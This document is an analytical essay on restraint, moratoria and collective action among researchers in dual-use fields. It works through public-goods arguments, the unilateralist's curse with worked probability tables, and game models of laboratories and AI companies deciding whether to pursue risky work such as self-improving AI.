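# Moral restraint and collective action among researchers in dual-use technologies

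## What researchers' restraint is and why a few can defeat it

Scientists and engineers sometimes agree not to do work they think is too dangerous. If twenty laboratories could do the work and only one does, the nineteen that declined have removed most of the danger, provided the danger was that each laboratory would add its own small risk of an accident. But if the danger comes from the result existing at all, their restraint may delay it for a while but does not reduce it.

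Dual-use research is research whose results can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. The term was originally narrower. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, trace it to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which in the 1990s applied it to technologies that underlie weapons of mass destruction and also have peaceful purposes. Export-control officials still use it for anything with both civilian and military uses. The broader definition above covers far more, so it needs a threshold. Under the one Douglas (2014) sets out in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, a person faces a dual-use problem when a project would create or spread knowledge, people could use that knowledge well or badly, and the risk of misuse is serious enough to make it unclear whether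 going ahead is permissible. Most research does not meet the last condition.

Restraint means choosing not to do, fund or publish work because it could harm others. It requires the ability to do the work, so a laboratory without the equipment is not exercising restraint. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), uses the word only for withholding a technology indefinitely, and treats delay separately; the wider sense also covers temporary halts. A moratorium halts a defined kind of work for a time or until certain conditions are met. Researchers can agree to one among themselves, or an authority can impose it. A holdout is a researcher, company or state that, whatever its intentions, goes ahead with work the others have agreed not to do.

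### Restraint as a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude anyone from it. Scott Barrett's example, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), is watching a meteor shower. Safety from a dangerous technology fits the definition. If nineteen laboratories prevent a disaster by holding back, they also protect the twentieth and everyone who never heard of the decision.

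The losses fall on those who hold back. Each laboratory that does so gives up a result and perhaps the credit for publishing first. Its staff may lose a grant or a salary, and a company loses profit. So each does best for itself if the others hold back and it does not. Benefiting from other people's restraint without sharing the losses is called free riding.

Juvshik's *AI Has a 'Free Rider' Problem* compares free riding to using a subway that other people's fares pay for. He was writing about the March 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4. The letter had no means of enforcement, and a company that ignored it could gain ground on its rivals while sharing in whatever safety their pause produced. Juvshik calls AI itself the public good, which seems slightly off, because a company can withhold its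 model from anyone who does not pay but cannot withhold the safety that a pause produces.

Restraint among researchers is probably harder to sustain than fare-paying on a subway. A passenger who dodges the fare saves only the fare, but a laboratory that refuses to hold back avoids the sacrifice and also gets the prize the others gave up. If nineteen of twenty laboratories hold back, the twentieth is sure to be first. Where being first is worth a lot, the temptation to break ranks therefore grows as more laboratories hold back.

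Punishing the holdout is also difficult. Two countries that share a lake can each threaten to pollute it again if the other does, and Barrett argues that such a threat is often credible. As the number of parties grows, carrying out the threat does more damage to those who made it, and the threat stops being credible. Other countries went on with the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty, after the United States stayed out. Nineteen laboratories are in much the same position, since they can retaliate in kind only by resuming the work they think dangerous. Any other penalty has to come from someone with something to withhold, such as a journal, an employer or a funder.

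The research group AI Impacts (2016) puts nuclear non-proliferation in a separate category called "mutual restraint" goods, which countries provide by refraining from something. The term doesn't specify how many countries must refrain before anyone is safer.

### Harm from one actor and harm that accumulates

Public goods differ in how individual contributions combine. One country, or a small group, can build a particle collider whose findings everyone shares. Cuts in greenhouse gases add up, so each country's cut helps a little. Eradicating a disease requires every country to take part, and one that doesn't can undo the work of the rest. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, de Neufville and Baum (2021) likewise separate AI outcomes that depend on a single actor from those that depend on some combination of actors. Researchers' restraint can work like emission cuts or like eradication,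 depending on the harm it is meant to prevent.

Suppose, for illustration, that each laboratory that does the work runs an independent 1% risk of a serious accident. With *k* laboratories, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99^*k*, which is about 18% for twenty laboratories, 10% for ten, and 1% for one. If nineteen of the twenty decline, they remove 17 of the 18 percentage points, and each refusal lowers the risk whatever the other laboratories do.

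Now suppose that the danger is a method that anyone can copy once it is public, and that there is an 18% chance of somebody using it to do great harm. One publication creates the whole 18%, and nineteen more add nothing. Restraint by 95% of researchers therefore gives the same long-run safety as no restraint at all. The holdout is not quite a "free rider", because it gets the prize but no safety from the others' restraint.

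Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, works through the same contrast with two players who each decide whether to have an AI system start designing its own, better successors. Starting brings a player a benefit of 1 and does expected damage *r* to both players. In the first case, the risks add up, so two projects do damage of 2*r*, and declining always spares both players *r*. In the second case, the process either ends in disaster no matter who starts it or never does. Two projects then carry the same risk as one, and declining doesn't reduce the damage if the other player has started. Conitzer compares this case to a duplex that may be extremely flammable, where one tenant's candle would burn down both apartments. If *r* is 1.5, a player in the first case does best to decline whatever the other does, but in the second case declining is best only if the other player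 declines too.

He suspects that the truth for self-improving AI lies somewhere in between, and that seems right for much dual-use research, since one project can cause both kinds of harm. Laboratory accidents add up as more laboratories do the work, but a single researcher can publish a dangerous result. A moratorium that nearly everyone keeps could therefore prevent many accidents but do very little to stop the knowledge from spreading. How the harms combine also determines whether the parties face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by going ahead although both would prefer that neither did, or a stag hunt, in which each does best by holding back as long as the others do.

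Even where one holdout is enough to develop a technology, the majority's restraint may delay it. One laboratory usually takes longer than twenty because it has fewer published results to build on and fewer trained people to hire. The length of the delay depends on who the holdout is, and it may be close to nothing if the holdout was already the front-runner.

The value of the time depends largely on how people use it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies as AI systems advance from automating programming to surpassing human scientists. In the model, the risk of catastrophe rises with capability and falls as safety research accumulates. Several of the inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents the results as illustrations, not estimates. With those inputs, a year of safety research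 cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by almost two thirds.

| Regime in Gan's model | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

When hazards add up across companies and one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry's risk falls by only part of what a rule binding all three companies would achieve. Partial restraint works better against this kind of hazard than against others.

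The more useful result, to my mind a reader outside AI could carry it to other fields, concerns safety research that teaches nothing.

In the model, if the rate of learning is zero, slowing down makes matters worse because dangerous systems stay in use for longer without becoming any safer. Where the danger starts only once the result exists, a delay has some value in itself because people live without that danger for longer. Any further benefit comes from the vaccines, detection methods or laws that people produce in the meantime.

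### Why some go ahead

Some holdouts disagree about the risk. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at an event organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to let AI systems improve themselves. Nearly everyone there was worried, but their suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure that an AI would not send probes across the universe. One member could not imagine any reasonable list and withdrew. Conitzer attributes these differences to the participants having different scenarios in mind. If people who share a concern differ this much, a wider field will almost certainly contain someone who sincerely thinks the work is safe enough. When any researcher can act alone, the most optimistic one decides whether the work goes ahead, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

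Other holdouts accept that the work is dangerous but go ahead because they expect a rival to do it. They may add that refusing changes nothing because someone else will do the work, which is the replacement argument. Maas reports a stronger version in Verfassungsblog, that holding back leaves the field to less scrupulous developers. These holdouts might accept a conditional commitment, a promise to hold back that binds only if named others, or enough others, do the same.

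Private gain is a different motive, because a researcher after fame or a company after profit may go ahead even when certain that everyone else will refrain. In Gan's model, each of the three companies gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the hazard that speed adds. None of the companies counts losses to the public, so even a rule they designed together would ignore those losses.

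Different motives call for different responses. Better evidence may persuade someone who doubts the risk, but it does little to restrain someone who already believes in the risk and fears a competitor. A penalty or a refusal of funds is more likely than evidence to deter someone seeking private gain. In practice the motives overlap. A person who stands to profit has a reason to believe the danger is small, and outsiders may be unable to tell this bias from honest disagreement.

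Other researchers do not weigh the danger at all. Douglas quotes Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, as saying that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". Douglas calls the underlying view scientific isolationism, the idea that scientists may make their decisions without appraising how others will use the knowledge. He thinks its best defence is a division of moral labour, in which other people take responsibility for how the knowledge is used, but he finds that this supports only a very weak form of the view.

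### Individuals, organisations and states

An individual can turn down a project, keep a result unpublished or resign, but this withdraws only one person's labour, and the employer can often hire someone else. An organisation can do more, since a university or company can bind its whole staff and a funder can turn down every applicant, but it cannot bind its competitors. Some organisations also give the matter little attention. Small and medium-sized AI firms, for example, told Boulanin and colleagues that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority. Williams-Jones argues in *When Intent Isn't Enough* that no single party oversees how knowledge passes from researchers through institutions and funders to its eventual users, so whoever notices a risk may lack the means to act on it.

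States can compel cooperation, and Barrett describes the state as an institution for overcoming this sort of problem through taxes, conscription and regulation. A government can order the twentieth laboratory to stop if it is in the same country as the other nineteen, but if it is abroad, somebody has to negotiate, and cooperation among states is again voluntary. A refusal at one level may therefore not stop the work, because the company can replace the researcher, a competitor can overtake the company, and the work can move to another country.

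Restraint does not always fail. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argues that under certain conditions a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest, though whether those conditions hold today is a separate question. Maas points out in Verfassungsblog that states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had undertaken or considered. Restraint may look rarer than it is because weapons that were never built get less attention. However, states gave up some programmes because of cost or feasibility, and Maas concedes that the reasons are hard to separate. He also thinks past restraint was easier where a technology took long to develop and offered no profit along the way. AI does not meet the second condition, since companies have been selling AI products for years.

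Several kinds of evidence bear on when restraint holds. Formal models show what follows from their assumptions but don't test whether those assumptions are true. In laboratory experiments, researchers can vary the number of selfish players and watch how the others respond, but the stakes are usually small. Surveys and open letters record what scientists say they would refuse to do, which may not match what they do when a grant depends on it. Case histories and funders' records cover decisions with real consequences, but there are few of them, and nobody can rerun a case without the holdout to see whether the outcome changes. The record for AI laboratories is recent and changes from month to month, and the companies wrote much of it.

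## Models of disagreement: why the most optimistic actor decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that even careful people who all want what is best for everyone will take a harmful step too often if each acts on a private judgement of it. This effect, the unilateralist's curse, follows from a short probability argument, so anyone can calculate its size.

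### The model

In a simple model, any of *N* actors can take some step alone, such as publishing a method that others could misuse. The step has a true value *V* for the common good, which is negative if it does more harm than good. *V* is the same whoever takes the step, and a second publication adds nothing to the first. Nobody knows *V*, but each actor has an estimate of it, equal to *V* plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and average zero, so no actor leans towards action or caution.

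Suppose the step is harmful. An actor wrongly goes ahead only if the error is larger than −*V*, which is what it takes to lift the estimate above zero. Write *F*(*x*) for the chance that an error is smaller than *x*. Each actor then holds back with probability *F*(−*V*), all *N* hold back with probability *F*(−*V*)^*N*, and the chance that at least one goes ahead is

*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

As the number of actors *N* grows, the probability *P* that at least one of them goes ahead approaches 1. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) give the one exception in an earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*: if errors have an upper limit and the step is so harmful that no possible error could make it look beneficial, nobody goes ahead. When the step is beneficial, extra actors help, because the group misses the benefit only if every one of them is too pessimistic. The group is therefore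 biased towards action even though none of its members is.

The winner's curse in auctions works the same way. Suppose several people bid for an item that is worth the same to all of them, but none knows its value. Their average estimate may be accurate, but the person with the highest estimate wins and probably pays too much. Bidders want private gain while the researchers in the model want the common good, but in both cases the most extreme estimate determines the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues contrast this with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result on why groups judge well. The average of many independent estimates gets closer to the truth as the group grows, while the highest estimate gets further from it. With normally distributed errors, the most optimistic of five people overestimates by 1.2 standard deviations on average, and the most optimistic of twenty by 1.9.

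### Twenty actors and one harmful step

Let *V* be −1 and let the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The harm is then about the size of a typical error, so the step is bad, but not so bad that everybody can see it. A single actor gets it wrong 16% of the time. The formula gives the rest of this table, except for the column for steps that need two actors, which requires a small extension of the formula.

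| Actors able to take the step | *V* = −1, one is enough | *V* = −1, two must join in | *V* = −2, one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0% | 2% |
| 2 | 29% | 3% | 4% |
| 4 | 50% | 12% | 9% |
| 5 | 58% | 18% | 11% |
| 10 | 82% | 49% | 21% |
| 20 | 97% | 85% | 37% |

With four actors, the probability that at least one takes the step is 49.9%, although Bostrom and colleagues describe it as passing 50%. With twenty actors, on average about seventeen (84%) judge the step correctly and hold back, so a survey of them would typically show strong support for restraint. Yet at least one actor takes the step 97% of the time.

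Persuading some of them to withdraw has surprisingly little effect at first. If ten of the twenty drop out, the chance that someone takes the step falls by only 15 percentage points, to 82%. It falls to 58% if fifteen drop out, and to 16% only if all but one do. Even these figures overstate the effect of most real pledges, because they assume that people withdraw whatever they think of the step. A pledge signed by the seventeen who already thought the step harmful changes nothing, since none of them was going to take it. Lowering the chance requires withdrawals among the three or so optimists, or a rule that binds laboratories before they have formed a view.

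Improving the actors' judgement reduces the risk more than withdrawal does. The formula depends only on the size of the harm relative to the errors, so the column for *V* = −2 also describes a step worth −1 whose judges make errors half as large. Halving the errors of all twenty cuts the chance that someone takes the step from 97% to 37%, slightly better than getting seventeen of them to withdraw. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning for AI systems that might deserve moral concern, has a similar calculation, in which ten organisations each misjudge a hard case 10% of the time. If criticism from inside and outside could cut this to 3%, as the essay supposes, the chance that all ten avoid the mistake would rise from about 35% to 74%.

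According to the essay, the curse also does not disappear when a step needs two actors. Requiring one partner protects a group of five fairly well, but a group of twenty usually includes two optimists, who can go ahead once they find each other.

### When people share the same errors

Researchers in one field read the same papers and often trained in the same laboratories, so their errors are probably correlated. Suppose the correlation between any two actors' errors is 0.5, with everything else as before. The chance that at least one of twenty goes ahead falls from 97% to about 65%, roughly the same as for six independent actors. If all twenty made the same error, the chance would be 16%, the same as for a single actor.

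Correlation between estimates makes the curse milder, but it also makes the majority's opinion less reliable. If a step's true value is −1, the average of twenty independent estimates would almost never be positive. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of even a very large group is positive about 8% of the time. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay that argues against the idea, imagines a society in which 90% of people take their opinion on a topic from one guru. The few who disagree look like unilateralists, although they may have reached their view from many independent directions. Similarly, if seventeen researchers hold back because they all trust the same review article, the one who disagrees might be the only one who checked it.

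Errors can also be biased towards optimism. People tend to overrate their own ideas, and a researcher who stands to gain a publication has a further reason to be optimistic. If each of five actors overrates the step by half a standard deviation, the chance that at least one goes ahead rises from 58% to 84%. Bostrom and colleagues treat such bias as a separate problem, since it would also mislead an actor working alone. A general bias towards caution does not remove the curse, because as long as large errors remain possible, someone will eventually make one as the number of actors grows.

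### Remedies and what they need

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for situations where each member of a group can act alone. Under this principle, anyone acting for the common good should become less likely to act alone, by just enough that the group's bias would disappear if everyone did the same. They suggest several ways to do this.

The most obvious remedy is to pool information before anyone acts. In the model, five actors who average their estimates go ahead wrongly only about 1% of the time, compared with 58% if each acts alone. Pooling requires that the actors can find one another, have time to talk and report their views honestly. Robert Aumann, a game theorist, proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions cannot go on disagreeing, but real researchers start from different assumptions and often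 disagree after hearing all the evidence. In dual-use research, sharing the information may also be the dangerous step itself, because experts cannot ask outsiders whether to release a hazardous finding without disclosing it to them.

An actor who cannot consult anyone can still require a higher expected benefit before acting. Bidders who understand the winner's curse make a similar adjustment when they bid less than they think an item is worth. A researcher would reason that publishing makes a difference only if everyone else holds back, and that if they do, they have probably judged publication harmful. A researcher who estimates only a slight net benefit should therefore not publish.

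Bostrom and colleagues work out the best threshold for a case in which *V* is equally likely to be good or bad (normally distributed around zero with a variance of 1), the errors have the same spread, and everyone uses the same threshold. With two actors, each should go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four only if it is above 1. If the step is worth −1, the chance that at least one of four actors goes ahead is 50% when each acts on any positive estimate, and 9% when they use the threshold of 1. But if the step is worth +1, all four hold back about 6% of the time under that threshold, and almost never when they act on any positive estimate.

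*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, builds on the same reasoning and concludes that the curse afflicts only people who fail to think this way. The post uses a result on jury voting by Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998). Suppose fifteen actors each have a private impression that is right 75% of the time, the step is as likely to be good as bad, and everyone with a favourable impression goes ahead. One actor's choice then makes a difference only if the other fourteen all have unfavourable impressions. That would be overwhelming evidence of harm, so an actor with a favourable impression would do better to hold back. Yet if all fifteen reason like this and hold back, the others' inaction is no evidence of their impressions, and each actor should go back to trusting their own.

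Actors can escape this circle by randomising. In one stable pattern of behaviour, an actor with a favourable impression goes ahead only about 15% of the time. With these numbers, someone takes a harmful step about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone follows first impressions. A majority vote would reduce this to 2%. Rational actors who cannot talk to each other can therefore avoid a near-certain mistake, but they still do badly, and a laboratory seems unlikely to decide at random whether to publish.

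Experimental evidence suggests that people don't fully make this correction. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares predictions with the average bids in a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman. Where the winner's curse applied, the average bid was 3.78, while bidders who fully allowed for it would have bid about 3. In a version where the same oversight leads people to bid too low, the average was 0.74, when they should have bid about 1. Where neither problem arose, the average was 2.03, almost exactly right. So the participants could work out what to bid when there was nothing to infer from other people's behaviour. Companies may do better. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues that found impressively rational bidding by firms in US federal auctions. But such firms can learn from losing money when they overbid in repeated auctions, whereas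 a researcher may face a decision about a dangerous result only once in a career.

The most direct evidence comes from *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024), which reports eight experiments with 1,518 people. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, and laypeople played economic games. Everyone who could impose an event had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it. Participants imposed it too often because they tended to act when it looked only slightly better than the alternative, without allowing for what others might know. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which made them more reluctant to act. This reluctance reduced the excess when few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. That is mildly encouraging for a field with three or four capable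 laboratories, although the professionals made only hypothetical decisions.

Deference places fewer demands on people's reasoning. Actors keep their own opinion of the step but let someone else decide whether to take it, which Bostrom and colleagues summarize as "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any agreed decider would help. If the tallest person in the group always decided, the chance of wrongly taking a step worth −1 would be 16%, however large the group. A majority vote among five would be wrong only about 3% of the time, because one badly mistaken estimate cannot decide the vote by itself.

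People can defer to existing laws or professional customs. Bostrom and colleagues mention a group of scientific journals that agreed to screen papers for especially dangerous content after two controversial studies in the early 2000s. If no suitable procedure exists, people can create one, as American microbiologists did when they halted recombinant DNA research in 1974 until they could meet to discuss it. But national law only moves the problem from researchers to countries, since the country most optimistic about the research is the most likely to allow it.

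People who cannot hold a vote can imagine one, and go ahead only if they think most of those able to take the step would approve. This needs no communication, but it relies on optimists realising that they are more optimistic than most of the others. If they assume that others share their view, as people tend to, they will overestimate approval and go ahead too often, though imagining the vote should still stop some of them.

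It is also unclear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to take the step leaves out anyone who thought it a bad idea and therefore never acquired the ability. In a dual-use field, this would exclude many of the people who have practised restraint longest and bias the result towards the enthusiasts. Widening the vote to everyone the step might affect seems fairer, but most of those people would lack the relevant knowledge, and if the finding is hazardous, nobody could safely share it with them. There is a case for excluding anyone who intends to go ahead whatever the result, since they would not be giving up any freedom to decide, as the other voters would.

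How well all these remedies work depends on how many people follow them. If ten of the twenty defer and hold back while the other ten act on their own judgement, the chance that someone takes a step worth −1 is 82%, the same as in a group of ten.

### When one actor can block a good project

Giving every actor a veto would prevent almost every harmful step, but it creates the same problem in reverse. If a project is worth +1 and any of twenty people can stop it, the chance that at least one misjudges it and stops it is again 97%, and now the most pessimistic person decides. One example of this reversed curse that Bostrom and colleagues give is the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution, sometimes no doubt out of national interest but sometimes perhaps because it honestly disagrees about the common good.

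A moratorium can fail because some researchers refuse to join, but it can also last too long. If lifting it requires everyone's agreement, one cautious member can keep it in force after the reasons for it have gone, blocking any vaccines or treatments the work would have produced.

*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* describes unilateral freedom and unanimous consent as the two ends of a scale. Majority rule sits in the middle and guards about equally against wrongly going ahead and wrongly halting. If wrongly going ahead would do far more harm, it makes sense to require more than a majority, though not necessarily everyone. Leaving people free to act alone does little damage if they can easily reverse a mistake, or if the person who acts bears the downsides while everyone shares the benefits.

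### The objection from history

Many people now admired for changing the world acted against the judgement of their peers, so a principle of conformity might have made history worse. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection and concede much of it. Their main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the US military position in Vietnam was. Most others with access presumably thought a leak would do harm, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed it, he would have kept quiet. In the 2013 version, they add that under the principle Galileo should apparently have heeded the Catholic Church and given up his work on the heliocentric theory, and they admit that this is embarrassing.

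They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than unsuccessful ones. One of their examples of failure is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting "little harm" and some hunting. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. They also argue that a wider electorate might have approved Ellsberg's leak, because the people with security clearances were not a fair sample of those the war affected. This seems right, but it also shows how much the principle's advice depends on who votes, which the principle does not settle.

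A deeper reply is that past societies may have had such strong pressures to conform that the curse brought them closer to a sensible amount of independence. If those pressures have weakened, as Bostrom and colleagues think they may have in science, where prizes go to whoever is original and first, the curse now does more harm. If the pressures are still strong, removing the curse alone could make matters worse. Bostrom and colleagues also consider the possibility that centuries of individual gambles on new knowledge might amount to one large bet on science, which could have been unwise and paid off by luck.

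*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* holds that the pressures to conform are as strong as ever. Dissenters still lose funding, promotion and acclaim, and some face lawsuits or prison, so a general principle of conformity would slow progress further. The essay lists people whose independent action did great good, including Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Holocaust, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. It accepts that weapons technology calls for special care, but says that people in that field already understand the dangers and that well-meaning individuals are at most a small part of the problem. It concludes that anyone who wants to stop a project should argue from that project's specific harms.

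The examples are weaker than they look, because the curse concerns people who share a goal and disagree about how to reach it, while Schindler and Tubman acted against people with very different goals. A commenter on the essay makes the same point about Galileo and Ellsberg. The demand for specific arguments is fair, though, because someone who says only "unilateralist's curse" to a colleague has given no evidence that the colleague's project is harmful.

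The essay's claim about dangerous technology is harder to accept, because people can understand that a technology is dangerous and still disagree about whether one more disclosure does net harm. In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out and published how a hydrogen bomb works, which only four governments were thought to know. Its staff accepted that this might help other countries build the bomb but thought it more important to break the secrecy around nuclear policy. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, was another case in which one scientist in a hundred went ahead with work that should have been left alone.

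Joseph Rotblat's decision is harder to judge. In 1939 Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he confided in colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. Bostrom and colleagues credit this with starting the British bomb project. Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb. He had wanted the common good throughout, but he could not take back the information he had shared.

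Other comments on the forum essay concern irreversibility. One commenter argues that unilateral action did little harm when an invention such as the machine gun would have arrived slightly later anyway, but that some future inventions could end civilisation. Another replies that people in every age could have said the same about their own time. History cannot settle the disagreement, because a civilisation destroyed by its own invention would not survive to record the mistake.

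### Where existing institutions already manage the problem

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model but argues that, in practice, societies already have many institutions that contain the curse, even when nobody designed them for it. For example, a city could probably afford to start cooling the planet by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere, but it is hard to believe that one would do so over the rest of the world's objections. International negotiation would get in the way and make governments share their estimates of the costs and benefits.

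Armstrong also describes a researcher whose computer model identifies a promising malaria drug but also warns of side effects. Many competing teams run similar searches, so the most optimistic team might well be wrong. The researcher should still pass the molecule on, because doing so only starts the next stage of trials, which exist to catch such mistakes. Entrepreneurs are similar in his view, since most of their ideas fail but society gains from the attempts. In both cases someone else can still stop the project or its failure stays small, so the disagreement model's assumption that one decision brings about the whole effect does not hold.

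He thinks the curse matters most for rare catastrophes, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and a single project can fall under all three. In 2016 he counted future AI among these cases, but not the AI of the time. He criticizes the researchers who made flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. When challenged, they relied on internal reviews, reviewers with closely aligned priorities and general appeals to the value of knowledge. These are normal ways to defend ordinary research, but nobody had designed those checks for a small chance of an enormous disaster. Because there is also little data on such disasters, experts have to rely on models, and their estimates vary more. In the formula, a wider spread makes it more likely that somebody will estimate the value of a harmful step to be above zero.

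## Models of competition: when one holdout makes the rest give up

Researchers can agree about how dangerous some work is and still go ahead with it, because whoever does the work gains something. Models of competition assume that the players know how large the harm is but each looks after its own interests, whereas in the model behind the unilateralist's curse, everyone wants the same thing and people differ only in their estimates. Models of competition are used to study whether one player's decision to go ahead gives the others a reason to follow.

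### Conitzer's game

At the FAR.AI event in October 2026, some participants described self-improving AI as a prisoner's dilemma, while others, including the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving, disagreed. Conitzer works out when each side is right using his two-player game, in which a player who goes ahead gains 1 and causes expected harm *r* to both players.

If the harms of two projects add up, going ahead changes a player's own payoff by 1 − *r*, whatever the other player does. When *r* is below 1, this is a gain, so both go ahead and each gets 1 − 2*r*. When *r* is above 1/2, that is worse than the 0 each would get if neither went ahead. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when *r* is between 1/2 and 1. The table below shows the payoffs for *r* = 3/4, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

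| Harms add up, *r* = 3/4 | Other goes ahead | Other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Go ahead** | −1/2, −1/2 | 1/4, −3/4 |
| **Hold back** | −3/4, 1/4 | 0, 0 |

Going ahead is better by 1/4 in either column, yet both players would prefer the 0 they get if both hold back to the −1/2 they get if both go ahead. Outside this range there is no dilemma. At *r* = 1/4, both players go ahead and are better off for it, with 1/2 each. At *r* = 3/2, joining a rival who goes ahead lowers a player's payoff from −3/2 to −2, so both hold back.

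The game changes if a second project adds no risk.

| A second project adds no harm, *r* = 3/2 | Other goes ahead | Other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Go ahead** | −1/2, −1/2 | −1/2, −3/2 |
| **Hold back** | −3/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

Now the best choice depends on what the rival does. If the rival holds back, a player gets 0 by holding back and −1/2 by going ahead. If the rival goes ahead, the player gets −3/2 by holding back and −1/2 by going ahead. Two outcomes are therefore stable, both players holding back and both going ahead, because in each case neither gains by changing course alone. This game is called a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can abandon the hunt to catch a rabbit alone.

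When a second project adds no harm, the two players never face a prisoner's dilemma. If *r* is below 1, both prefer going ahead together to holding back together. If *r* is above 1, they are in a stag hunt, which Conitzer notes is closer to the replacement argument that people sometimes give for starting. In this game, that argument is correct if the other side really is going ahead.

In Conitzer's possibly flammable duplex, a tenant living alone would never light a candle, yet both tenants may light them if each expects the other to. It is odd that they would end up doing this, and his best explanation is that they drifted into it. For years they burned tiny candles that gave off little heat, until one day the shops had only large ones. The risk is suddenly serious, but each tenant still expects the other to carry on as usual. He suspects AI companies are in a similar position, because they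 are used to everyone pushing ahead with less ambitious systems. He thinks the players should be able to coordinate on holding back, since the large candles have changed the game.

Suppose a player thinks there is a chance *q* that the rival will go ahead. Holding back then loses *qr* on average, while going ahead yields 1 − *r* for certain, so holding back is better as long as *q* is below 1 − 1/*r*. The larger the shared harm *r*, the less the player needs to trust the rival. The threshold is one third when *r* = 3/2 and 90% when *r* = 10.

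### From two laboratories to twenty

Conitzer stops at two players, and the following extension to twenty laboratories is not his. Each laboratory still gains 1 by going ahead.

If extra projects add no risk and one holdout goes ahead, each of the other nineteen loses *r* whether or not it joins, and joining still brings 1. None of them then has a selfish reason to hold back, however large *r* is. A single holdout can therefore lead all the others to go ahead too.

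A laboratory that counts the public's losses as its own has a larger *r*, which gives it a stronger reason to hold back as long as everyone else does. Once somebody else has gone ahead, however, the public loses the same amount whatever this laboratory decides. Then only a moral reluctance to take part in the work can keep it out, like that of a doctor who won't assist at an execution that will take place anyway. This reluctance has to be larger than the private gain.

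The other laboratories may give up restraint before a holdout appears, because they expect one. With *r* = 3/2, each laboratory holds back only if it puts the chance of any exception among the other nineteen below one third. If they decide independently, each must have about a 98% chance of holding back, or about 89% even with *r* = 10. The required chance is much lower with only two laboratories.

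Where harms add up, one holdout gives the other laboratories no reason to abandon restraint. Going ahead changes a laboratory's payoff by 1 − *r* however many others have already done so. If *r* is above 1, the remaining nineteen still do best to hold back. If *r* is below 1, selfish laboratories go ahead with or without a holdout. Nor does a holdout weaken the reason to hold back out of concern for others, because each refusal still spares all twenty laboratories a loss of *r*. A laboratory that weighs the others' losses equally with its own will therefore hold back whenever *r* is above 1/20.

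Between these extremes, each extra project adds some fraction of the harm done by the first. A laboratory then gains from following a holdout only if the added harm to itself is less than 1. If *r* is 10, the others should stay out as long as each new project adds more than a tenth of the original harm. So even where most of the danger comes from the result existing, the risk of further accidents may be enough to keep selfish laboratories from joining.

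The game assumes that the gain stays at 1 however many laboratories go ahead. In science, though, most of the credit goes to whoever publishes first, so a laboratory that starts after the holdout may gain very little, and a mild reluctance will keep it out. A company can often make money from the second or third product on the market, so following is more attractive.

The other assumption is that the players suffer enough of the harm to care. An accident in a biology laboratory might hurt millions of people, but the researchers' own expected loss is probably tiny compared with the value of an important paper. If *r* is below 1/20 and harms add up, the public bears the loss, but all twenty laboratories are better off when everyone goes ahead, so they have no collective-action problem among themselves.

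### Thresholds

Conitzer's players all respond in the same way, but real laboratories differ in how readily they follow others. Granovetter (1978) modeled such differences in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must join before that person does, which is the point where the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs. His main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot, but he meant the model for any choice between two options where the costs or benefits depend on how many others choose each one.

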